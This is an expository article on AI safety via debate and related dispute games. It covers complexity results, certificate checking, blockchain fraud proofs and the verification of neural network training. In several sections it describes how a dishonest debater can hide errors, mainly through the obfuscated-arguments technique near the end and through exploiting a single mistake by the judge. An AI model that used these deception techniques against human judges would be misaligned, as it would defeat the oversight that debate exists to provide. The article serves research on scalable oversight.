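At the other extreme, Bob finds a particular flaw either every time or never, so a second win adds no evidence to the first. The table compares the two cases, again starting from even odds and assuming that true claims always win.

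| Chance that Bob finds a flaw (f) | One win | Ten wins, independent misses | Ten wins, same flaws missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | above 0.9999 | 0.91 |

Copies of one AI model are likely to fall somewhere in between. They share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, but random variation in their output can lead them to examine different parts of a claim, which makes some of their misses independent. This variation doesn't help with a flaw that none of them can recognise. If every copy tests Alice's claim about squares only on numbers below 7, she will win every debate, no matter how many copies she faces.

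Using different models should help to the extent that they miss different flaws. Researchers can measure this overlap by giving the models the same false claims and counting how often they all miss the flaw. Each model's success rate is not enough, because two models that each find nine flaws in ten may both miss the same one.

### Checking the whole strategy

A sceptic who has Alice's complete strategy no longer needs to know how good Bob is. The formula game uses what logicians call quantified Boolean formulas, and programs that solve them can often output the winner's strategy along with the answer.

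The most direct way to write down a strategy is as a tree that branches at each of Bob's moves. *Representing Policies for Quantified Boolean Formulae* (Coste-Marquis, Fargier and colleagues, 2006) shows that a computer can check such a tree in time polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the formula. But the tree may be very large. If Bob makes 20 yes-or-no moves, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, branches.

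Functions can describe Alice's strategy far more compactly. Each of her variables gets a function, called a Skolem function, that computes its value from Bob's earlier moves. If she always chooses the opposite of Bob's last value, 20 copies of the function "not" replace the million branches.

To check the functions, the sceptic puts them into the formula in place of Alice's variables. This leaves a statement about Bob's variables alone, as *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026) describes. In the earlier example, "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", replacing y with "not x" gives "exactly one of x and not x is true". This holds for both values of x, so Alice's strategy wins every play.

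The sceptic must also check that each function uses only moves that Alice could have seen. Suppose the order is reversed, and the claim is "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true". This is false, because Bob can copy Alice's value. Replacing y with "not x" would still produce the same true statement as before, but Alice can't use that function because she has to choose y before she knows x. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both checks in its method.

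After the substitution, the remaining question is whether the statement holds for every choice Bob can make, which is a question of propositional validity. A computer can try all million or so cases for 20 variables but can't try them all for 200. Programs called SAT solvers can often search for a counterexample without trying every case. *Certified DQBF Solving by Definition Extraction* (Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider, 2021) uses a SAT solver this way while building a strategy. The solver either confirms that the proposed functions work or returns a set of moves that beats them, in which case the program repairs the functions and tries again. The method handles a more general kind of formula, which specifies separately for each reply which of Bob's moves it may depend on.

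If the solver runs to the end and works correctly, it is a Bob with f = 1 for the strategy under test, so if it finds no winning attack, none exists. This is a much stronger result than a debater's failure to find an attack, since the debater may have missed one.

A short description of a strategy is not always a certificate by itself. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that if all the variables belong to Bob, Alice's strategy is to do nothing, which takes no space to write down. But checking that this strategy wins requires answering the original question. In such cases the sceptic also needs a proof of the propositional statement, which may be long.

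They also consider what to do when no strategy wins every play. Take the claim "for every a and b there is a c such that a implies c and b implies not c". If Bob makes both a and b true, no value of c works, but Alice can win in the other three cases. She can give a partial strategy that marks the case she cannot win. This certifies that the claim holds outside the marked case, but does not certify the original claim.

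### Getting a strategy out of a solver's proof

A solver often arrives at its answer through a proof, and the winning strategy can be read off from that proof. Karthikeyan and colleagues explain one method with an example that amounts to this claim:

for every a there is a b such that for every c, an odd number of a, b and c are true.

The claim is false because Bob chooses c last and can always make the number even. Solvers usually work with a formula split into clauses that must all hold, and here there are four:

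1. a or b or c
2. a or not b or not c
3. not a or b or not c
4. not a or not b or c

In clause 3, Bob can always make "not c" false because he chooses c after Alice has chosen b. Alice therefore needs "not a or b" to be true. By the same reasoning, clause 4 requires "not a or not b". She cannot make b both true and false, so she can meet both requirements only if a is false. But Bob chooses a and can make it true. This derivation, called a Q-resolution proof, shows that Alice cannot win.

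Following the proof backwards gives Bob's strategy: he makes a true, waits for Alice to choose b, and then makes c the opposite of b. If she makes b false, his choice of c breaks clause 3, and if she makes b true, it breaks clause 4. Karthikeyan and colleagues give another strategy that works, in which a is false and c equals b. Functions that describe the attacker's replies are called Herbrand functions, and they certify that a formula is false. To check them, the sceptic puts them into the formula and confirms that no choice of Alice's makes it true.

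For the solver in *Solving QBF by Abstraction* (2016), the time needed to extract the functions and the size of those functions grow at most in proportion to the length of the record the solver keeps of its work. *The QBF Gallery* (2015), a comparison of QBF solvers, describes two tools, QBFcert and ResQu, that extract functions from Q-resolution proofs. A user can use the extracted functions to check a solver's answer without trusting the solver.

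The functions can also be useful in themselves. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) uses QBFcert to design circuits that must keep a system safe whatever inputs arrive. The environment plays Bob's role, and Alice's winning strategy is the circuit.

A small final strategy can require a very large proof. *SAT-Based Methods for Circuit Synthesis* (2014) reports that QBFcert's intermediate files could reach hundreds of gigabytes. Conversely, Karthikeyan and colleagues note that a strategy can be much larger than a Q-resolution proof of the same answer.

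A player can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she has a winning strategy without revealing it. Such a proof would settle whether she has a winning strategy, which no number of won plays can do. On a standard collection of test formulas, researchers could verify 82% of the winning strategies within 100 seconds, counting only formulas for which they could obtain a strategy.

### How large must a strategy be?

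Functions avoid the million-branch tree when the replies follow a compact rule, but some formulas may have no such rule. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that every Boolean formula has a Skolem function with a polynomial-size circuit exactly when every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits. Most complexity theorists doubt that all NP problems have them, so some strategies probably have to be very large. Proving this would be as hard as proving that some NP problems lack polynomial-size circuits.

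*A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"* (2023) shows that if every true quantified Boolean formula had Skolem functions of polynomial size, any game would reduce to two moves, however many times the players alternate. Alice would write down her functions, and Bob would look for values that defeat them. The formula would be true exactly when Alice has short functions that satisfy the condition for every choice of Bob's. PSPACE would then equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller. If they are right, there are true formulas for which Alice has a winning strategy, but every such strategy is too large to write down.

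## How can a weak judge settle a question it could not answer alone?

When every winning strategy is too large to write down, a sceptic cannot check one, but a judge can still watch two players compete. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2¹⁰⁰ whole numbers are prime. The judge can add, and can test any one number for primality, but could never test all of the roughly 10³⁰ numbers. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that lets the judge settle the count anyway.

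For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to seven. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that range into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. She then claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last claim, and she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false claim to challenge. If she had claimed six primes, she could have answered every challenge truthfully.

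A debate over how many of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers are prime takes 100 challenges, and the judge does 100 additions and one primality test. Without a debate, the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

### Why debate reaches exactly PSPACE

In the general theorem, the judge is an algorithm that reads the question and the transcript and names the winner in polynomial time, so the transcript can be only polynomially long. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The debate decides a yes-or-no problem if Alice has a winning strategy whenever the answer is yes and Bob has one whenever it is no.

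A judge can decide harder problems as the number of statements in the debate grows. With no statements, the judge can decide only problems in P. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, because she can state a certificate for the judge to check. If Bob may reply once, the debate reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further statement adds a level. With polynomially many statements, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

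Every problem in PSPACE has a debate, based on the game that Alice and Bob played earlier on quantified Boolean formulas. These formulas are complete for PSPACE, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any question in PSPACE into a formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The judge translates the question, the debaters play the formula game, and the judge evaluates the result, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

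The translation uses the same halving as the prime count. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so if it ever halts, it does so within 2ᵐ steps, since otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. The computer gets from state a to state b in 2ᵐ steps exactly when it passes through some state c halfway. Writing out both halves in full would double the formula at each halving. "For every" avoids this, because one clause can cover both halves:

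there is a c such that, for each of the pairs (a, c) and (c, b), the computer gets from the first state to the second in 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps.

In the debate, Alice names the computer's state halfway through the run, and Bob chooses which half to challenge. They then repeat this on the chosen half. If the computer has m bits of memory and runs for up to 2ᵐ steps, each round adds a small multiple of m symbols to the transcript, and m rounds leave a single step of computation, which is easy to check. For a computer with 1,000 bits of memory, a run of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps becomes a debate of 1,000 rounds, with a transcript of about a million bits.

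The other half of the proof shows that a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate. It can try every possible move in turn, follow each line of play to its end, run the judge's algorithm to get the verdict, and back up. This takes exponential time, but the computer needs to remember only the current line and a little about each position on it, and it can reuse that memory for the next line. Therefore, no debate of this kind can decide a problem outside PSPACE.

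Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had proved the same equality by 1981 for what they called alternating machines. At some steps, such a machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance. At others, it accepts only if all of them do. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) describes their result as a game in which two all-powerful players argue before a polynomial-time referee. The 2018 proposal replaces that referee with a person.

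Changing the rules does not easily change the class. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1985 that it remains PSPACE even if Bob chooses his moves by tossing coins, as long as "yes" means that Alice can win with probability at least one half. But a single play is then weak evidence for either answer, because her best chance of winning may be just above or just below one half.

### Private questions

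In all these games, both debaters see every statement. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published results on games in which the judge questions each debater privately. With polynomially many rounds, these private games decide exactly the problems in EXP, which contains PSPACE and consists of the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with the protocols for EXP, and Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with the proof that such games cannot decide any problem outside EXP.

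Backtracking no longer finds the winner, because when information is hidden, a player may need to choose at random, as in the game where Bob secretly picks 0 or 1. An algorithm then has to consider together all the positions that look the same to a player. It can still solve the game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but that tree is exponentially large.

If each debater answers only once, the judge can settle only the problems in PSPACE. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) described the case of any fixed number of turns from three up as still open. Feige and Kilian's protocols also turn the question into statements about polynomials, which the judge cannot do if the judging depends partly on a person's opinion.

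### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI, describes a problem that arose when people debated physics questions. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

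The same thing happens in the halving debate when the computer's memory is too large to describe to the judge. Alice can give only a vague description of the halfway state. She may then be able to defend whichever half Bob challenges by choosing an interpretation that makes it true, even though no single interpretation makes both halves true.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let Bob question copies of Alice from earlier in the debate. The copies cannot communicate with each other and know nothing of what has happened since. Bob can ask one of them for a particular bit of the halfway state, and its answer cannot depend on which half he later attacks. If the copies always give the same answers, Alice is committed to a complete state, though nobody has to write it down, and Bob can challenge the half that this state makes false. If the answers vary, he can show the judge a contradiction.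 The proposed rules let him ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

With this change, debate can decide every problem in NEXP, which is like NP except that the certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, suppose a short program generates 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, and the question is whether any assignment satisfies them all. Alice cannot show the judge her whole assignment, but Bob can name a clause he thinks it violates. The judge then asks a separate copy of Alice for the value of each variable in that clause.

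The copies have to be separate. Take these four clauses, which no assignment can satisfy together:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

If Alice heard which clause Bob had named, she could say that a is true for clause 1 and false for clause 3, and she would never lose. A copy that is asked only "what is a?" cannot fit its answer to the clause. If the copies always answer that a is true, clause 3 or clause 4 fails whatever they say about c.

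Bob still has to know which of the 2¹⁰⁰ clauses to name. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows how the other would answer. The result depends on this strong assumption.

A player with imperfect recall forgets what happened earlier in the game, and so answers much as separate copies would. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) showed that if only the player arguing for "yes" forgets, such games decide exactly the problems in NEXP. If both players forget, the games can decide more, including all of EXP^NP (exponential time with an oracle for NP), according to *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017). Since Barnes and colleagues let each debater question the other's copies, NEXP may be only a lower bound for their protocol.

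They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A debater does best if its own copies can predict it but its opponent cannot, and the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Anything that helps a player match its teammate also helps the other team predict the move. If there is no equilibrium, it is unclear what training would converge to.

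### How much does the judge have to read?

A polynomial-time judge may still have far more to read than a person has time for. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the bits that the judge has to look at. The debate is over whether a fixed function of an n-bit input equals 0 or 1. The debaters see the input and write a transcript of any length. The judge then looks up bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can use each bit to decide where to look next. The function's debate query complexity is the smallest number of look-ups that allows the honest debater to always win.

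The upper bound applies to any function that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two earlier values by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". If the circuit has s gates, reading log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate is enough for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that the output is 0. She writes down a value for every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more. If Alice is right about the output, she can write the true values and Bob will find no error. If the output is really 1, she has either written 1 at the last gate, which contradicts her claim and loses her the debate, or made an error at some gate that Bob can name. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits of a transcript more than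 a billion bits long.

The main theorem applies this trick to the judge. In a debate for a PSPACE problem, the judge's own algorithm is a circuit of polynomial size. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take in reading it, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although it involves no copies. The real judge checks only the step Bob names, so it makes at most a constant times log n look-ups, written O(log n).

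The converse also holds. If the judge makes ℓ look-ups, each with two possible results, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where the judge could ever look. If ℓ is O(log n), that number is polynomial in n. The debaters can then skip the rounds the judge could never read, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do. The functions with O(log n) query complexity are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the algorithm may also use a polynomial amount of advice, such as this table, that depends only on the length of the input.

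To illustrate the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of it. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, the upper bound is about 63 queries, which is still a very small part of the input.

If the answer can depend on any bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂(n) look-ups, because with fewer, some input bit would go unread in every debate. Letting the judge toss coins and err a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three look-ups. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers. They construct a transcript in which Alice argues as she honestly would on one input and Bob argues as he honestly would on the other. This transcript is possible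 on both inputs, so the judge must read the bit that differs.

The upper and lower bounds are close enough that narrowing the gap would answer questions about circuits. If someone proved that a function in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 look-ups, the upper bound would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit function is about 5n. For inputs of 2²⁰ bits, proving that 26 look-ups are necessary, instead of 20, would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

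An earlier result lets the judge read even less of the transcript. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) show that if the judge tosses O(log n) coins to decide where to look, a constant number of transcript bits is enough for any problem in PSPACE, whatever the length of the input. The debaters have to write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads each statement over many bits. This does not contradict the log₂(n) bound, because the judge may accept a false claim with some fixed probability and can read the input for free.

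A judge can also manage with very little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that a judge can referee a debate for any problem in P even if its memory and number of coin tosses stay fixed as the input grows. The debaters, Alice and Bob, simulate a machine with several heads that move along the input, and Alice reports what every head reads. The judge can follow only one head, so it secretly picks one and checks her reports about it. If she lies about another head, Bob concedes the round and a new one begins. For a machine with four heads, 35 rounds with two coin tosses each keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%.

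### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the debaters play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that compares debate with other proposals for training AI systems, states that the judge can trust the answer if the judge knows that the model is optimal, which is different from being able to verify the answer. In the prime count, suppose Alice overstates the number of primes by one among the 2¹⁰⁰ numbers and tells the truth about every range that does not contain the false prime. To catch her, Bob has to choose the half with the false count 100 times in a row. If he guesses, his chance of doing so is about one in 10³⁰, so her win is practically worthless as evidence that her answer is correct.

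The theorems also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest side may need it, since even a truthful Alice has to know the exact number of primes in enormous ranges. A reader of the 2020 post objected that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, and PSPACE is larger, then no machine can play optimally on all the questions the theorems cover. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what optimal play would achieve, just as it is reassuring when a training algorithm provably finds the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and conclude only that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not be what limits debate.

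Finally, the judge has to apply the rule correctly every time. The rule must also be explicit to keep the query counts low, because Alice cannot write out the judge's computation if part of it happens in a person's head. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges without an explicit rule among their open problems.

Even one mistake by the judge can let a false answer win. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number up to 128. Alice can claim that there are 32 primes up to 128, when there are 31. She adds one to her count for every range that contains 91 and tells the truth about the rest. The only false counts Bob can challenge lead to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If she gives the correct total instead, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and win.

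## Where do dispute games already certify computations?

The honest side has a much easier job when the question is what a published computer program outputs, because it can find every right answer by running the program. The judge can be another program that checks a single step, so nobody has to rely on a judge who might get the arithmetic wrong. Engineers have built debates of this kind, called dispute games, and some now protect real money.

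In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer who asks several untrusted cloud servers to run the same program. If two servers report different results, a referee, who may be the client, works out which one is wrong without rerunning the whole program. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. This arrangement is called refereed delegation. The three researchers built a prototype, Quin, that handled Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also contains a one-round protocol for computations that run very fast in parallel. The protocol extends a technique from Feige and Kilian's private games.

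### Finding one wrong step in a billion

Suppose the program takes 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion. The computer's state after each step is everything in its memory and registers. Alice and Bob start from the same state and report different final states, so there must be a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.

The referee asks both players for the state halfway through. If their answers match, the referee searches the second half for the disputed step, and otherwise the first half. Either way, half as many steps remain, and the players agree on the state at the start but not at the end. Suppose Bob makes a mistake at step 700,000,000 and all his later states are wrong too.

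| Round | State the referee asks for | Answers | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | Same | 536,870,912 to 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | Different | 536,870,912 to 805,306,368 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | Same | 671,088,640 to 805,306,368 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | Different | 671,088,640 to 738,197,504 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | Same | 699,999,999 to 700,000,000 |

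After 30 rounds, the referee takes the state both agree on, runs one step and compares the result with the two reports. At most one can match. If Bob sometimes returned to the right states after a mistake, the search might find a later mistake instead of the first, but any mistake exposes him.

### Holding the players to their story

A state can be many gigabytes long, so the players send its hash, a short fingerprint computed by a fixed public function. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. So once Alice has sent the hash of her halfway state, she cannot later produce a different state that matches it.

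Barnes and colleagues needed separate copies of Alice to stop her from reinterpreting a vague halfway state, but here a hash is enough. But soundness then holds only against liars who cannot break the hash function, whereas the PSPACE theorems allow debaters unlimited computing power.

The referee must also be able to run the disputed step without receiving the whole state, so the players use a Merkle tree. They hash each small piece of the memory, then hash the hashes in pairs, and continue until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove what one piece contained, a player sends that piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recomputes the root. With 2³⁰ pieces, this takes only 30 neighbouring hashes. If the disputed step adds two numbers, the referee needs little more than the instruction, the two numbers and their hashes.

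### Blockchains as referees

Ethereum is a public blockchain on which many computers run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and agree on the results. It can settle disputes reliably, but computing on it is expensive. Optimistic rollups are separate blockchains that process transactions themselves and post the results to Ethereum, where a result stands unless someone challenges it in time.

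The rollup Arbitrum launched its first dispute protocol in 2020. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between Daria, who defends a result, and Charlie, who challenges it. Daria posts a hash of the midpoint state, Charlie picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. Daria must then prove that step to a smart contract. The game is much like the protocol of Canetti and his co-authors, except that each player has a chess clock and loses when it runs out.

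In this version, Daria commits only to the final state, so she could defend a correct result and lose on purpose by posting a false midpoint. An attacker with N identities could cause long delays by having all but one support the correct result and lose to the last one as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that this would delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods, or 20 weeks with ten identities and week-long periods. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group take part.

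Its replacement, BoLD, makes every participant use the root of a Merkle tree to commit at the start to the whole sequence of states. Each commitment then fits only one midpoint, so an honest participant can continue a correct argument that someone else began. BoLD has been live on the Arbitrum One and Nova blockchains since February 2025, according to Arbitrum, and anyone can take part.

According to Arbitrum's *BoLD* technical documentation, one claim may cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, and each block may take up to 2⁴² steps to process. The participants narrow their dispute to one block, then to a stretch of 2²³ steps within it, and finally to a single step. This takes at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings, after which Ethereum runs one step out of as many as 2⁶⁸. The search has three levels because committing to every step of a block at once would take too much storage.

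Optimism, another rollup, opened its dispute game to the public in June 2024, as it announced in *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack*. At the end of a dispute, Optimism's smart contract executes one processor instruction. The upgrade proposal, *[FINAL] Protocol Upgrade #7*, also describes op-challenger, a program that automatically disputes false claims and defends true ones. Anyone can therefore run the honest side's winning strategy as software. The program computes the right result and compares it with the claim, so it does not miss flaws as the Bob who tests random numbers can.

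### Someone has to turn up

A perfect strategy helps only if someone plays it. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that these protocols rely on at least one honest and diligent participant who is watching and motivated enough to start a dispute. That participant's moves must also reach the referee. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that an attacker who keeps honest moves off Ethereum can prevent the honest side from winning. This is why the major optimistic rollups allow about seven days for challenges, even though the moves might take only a few hours.

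Arbitrum One discourages false claims by requiring anyone who posts results to put up a bond of 3,600 ether, which they lose if they are dishonest. Honest participants may also need a lot of money to fight many disputes at once. They can pool their funds to post a bond, and the protocol refunds it when they win.

Base, a rollup incubated by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, decided that these conditions were too demanding and replaced its interactive game. According to its documentation, withdrawals took at least seven days, and a false result could become final if challengers could not pay to dispute every bad claim. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that the replacement went live in May 2026. A program on secure hardware now issues a proof for each result, and anyone can support or dispute that result with a zero-knowledge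 proof. When both kinds of proof agree, withdrawals can settle in a day.

### A game for every proposition

The rollups' games settle only claims that a program leads from one state to another. *Type-theoretic dispute protocols*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, asks whether designers could automatically derive a game from any proposition and the winning strategy from a proof of that proposition.

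Its example is an asset that Alice and Bob pass between them without recording each transfer on the blockchain. To hand it over, the owner signs the current time and sends the signature to the other person. So Alice owns the asset if there is a time t that Bob has signed, and no time from t onwards that Alice has signed. To withdraw the asset, she must produce a signature of Bob's, and Bob can defeat her by producing one of hers from the same time or later. If Bob signed at 10 am and Alice at noon, she cannot win with his 10 am signature. If he signed again at 3 pm, she can win with that one. The moves follow from the wording of the claim. Alice supplies the time that "there is" requires, and Bob looks for a counterexample to "no time".

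Ben Jones and Karl Floersch had already used Lorenzen's dialogues to design a "universal adjudicator" that treats any proposition as a game. The post adds a "universal advocate" that treats any proof as a winning strategy. It uses type theory, in which a proof is a program that constructs evidence for a statement. The proponent submits a program meant to produce evidence for the claim, and the opponent submits one meant to turn any such evidence into a contradiction. Either may leave holes in their program at points they expect the computation never to reach. The adjudicator runs the opponent's program on the proponent's. Since nothing can be evidence for a contradiction, the run must stop at a hole, and whoever left that hole loses.

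The holes are needed for claims about events. Suppose the proponent claims that someone has revealed the secret number behind a hash. If nobody has, logic alone gives the opponent no way to prove the claim false. He can still submit a program that waits for the secret and has a hole after it. If the proponent doesn't have the secret, she has to leave a hole where it should go, so the run stops there and she loses. If she has it, the run continues to his hole and she wins. This extends the link between proofs and strategies to facts outside logic, but it is still a proposal, and the post reports no deployment.

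### Disputes over training a neural network

Someone who pays a company to train a neural network has the same problem as the client of a cloud server. The company might stop training early and return an approximate result, or plant a backdoor in the model. Cryptographic proofs can rule out both, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, so they adapted refereed delegation instead. An earlier system, Agatha, used a similar method to check the outputs of trained networks, and Verde also covers training.

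In each training step, the program processes some data and adjusts the model's weights. Hashing the weights of a large model takes several seconds, so doing it after every step would add a lot of time. In Verde, the companies instead save a limited number of checkpoints. If they save 20 in a run of 8,000 steps, comparing the hashes narrows a dispute to 400 steps. Both companies rerun those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20 to find the one on which they differ, so each company repeats about 5% of the run in total. With so few hashes at each level, sending them all at once is quicker than a binary search.

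A single training step can still be too much for the referee, but it is made up of smaller operations such as matrix multiplications. The companies hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where their records differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee compares it with what they have already committed to. The referee has to run the operation only if they agree on everything except its output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

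### When honest computers disagree

The method assumes that honest companies get identical results, but rounding can make their results differ. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many operations in parallel, and different models of GPU may add the same numbers in different orders. Two honest companies could then report different hashes, and the referee would reject at least one of them.

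Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of arithmetic operations wherever it affects the result. For example, each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps lets a GPU compute different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a set order. This uses the hardware less efficiently, and the table shows how much extra time it took on three GPUs.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
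|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

At least two companies must do the work, so training the smaller Llama on the A100 costs about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) as much as ordinary training by one company, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof would cost.

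Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another solution in 2024. Their method computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way, so that a second computer can copy them. It slows training by only 20 to 40%, but produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It can also fail if an error grows beyond the extra digits.

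When Arun and colleagues published RepOps, it worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per company, while large models train on many GPUs at once. They expected the same principle to work with many GPUs but left that to future work. Using Ethereum as the referee would also require more development, because its smart contracts lack the built-in floating-point arithmetic that neural networks use.

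### A correct output can still be false

The referee accepts the output that the stated program produces on the stated input if at least one honest participant responds in time and the referee's own code is correct. If every company is dishonest, Verde's referee still accepts one of their outputs, and if they all report the same false output, no dispute starts. Arun and colleagues therefore want companies that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same faults, as companies renting the same data centre might.

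For a training run, this rules out skipped steps and backdoors that the company added, but honest training will reproduce any backdoor in the client's own data. Answers have the same limit. If a language model replies that 91 is prime, a dispute game can certify that the model gives this reply to this prompt, provided that any random choices come from an agreed seed, but not that the reply is true. A certified output from a program that tests for primes does settle the question, because mathematicians can prove that the program answers "prime" only when the number is prime, but nobody has such a proof for a language model.

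## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

In a dispute game, Bob can always find Alice's false step by running the program himself, but debaters arguing about physics have no program to run. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which experts argued about physics questions before non-expert judges. A debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew must contain an error, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

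Obfuscated arguments worked even though the researchers had already screened the judges and changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. To prevent evasion, for example, each debater had to state a set of claims, and the debate then continued on one disputed claim at a time until the judge could settle it. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

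### How to hide an error

Alice starts with a wrong answer. She picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of the two claims is false, but Bob may not know which. She defends each claim in the same way, then does the same for the new claims this produces.

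Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false statement Alice has to defend, and let A, B and C be statements that, as far as either debater can tell, are as likely to be true as false. Alice argues for F by claiming "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, the first claim is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true. She then splits "A" in the same way using B, and "A implies F" using C.

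| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A and B are both false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A and C are both true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

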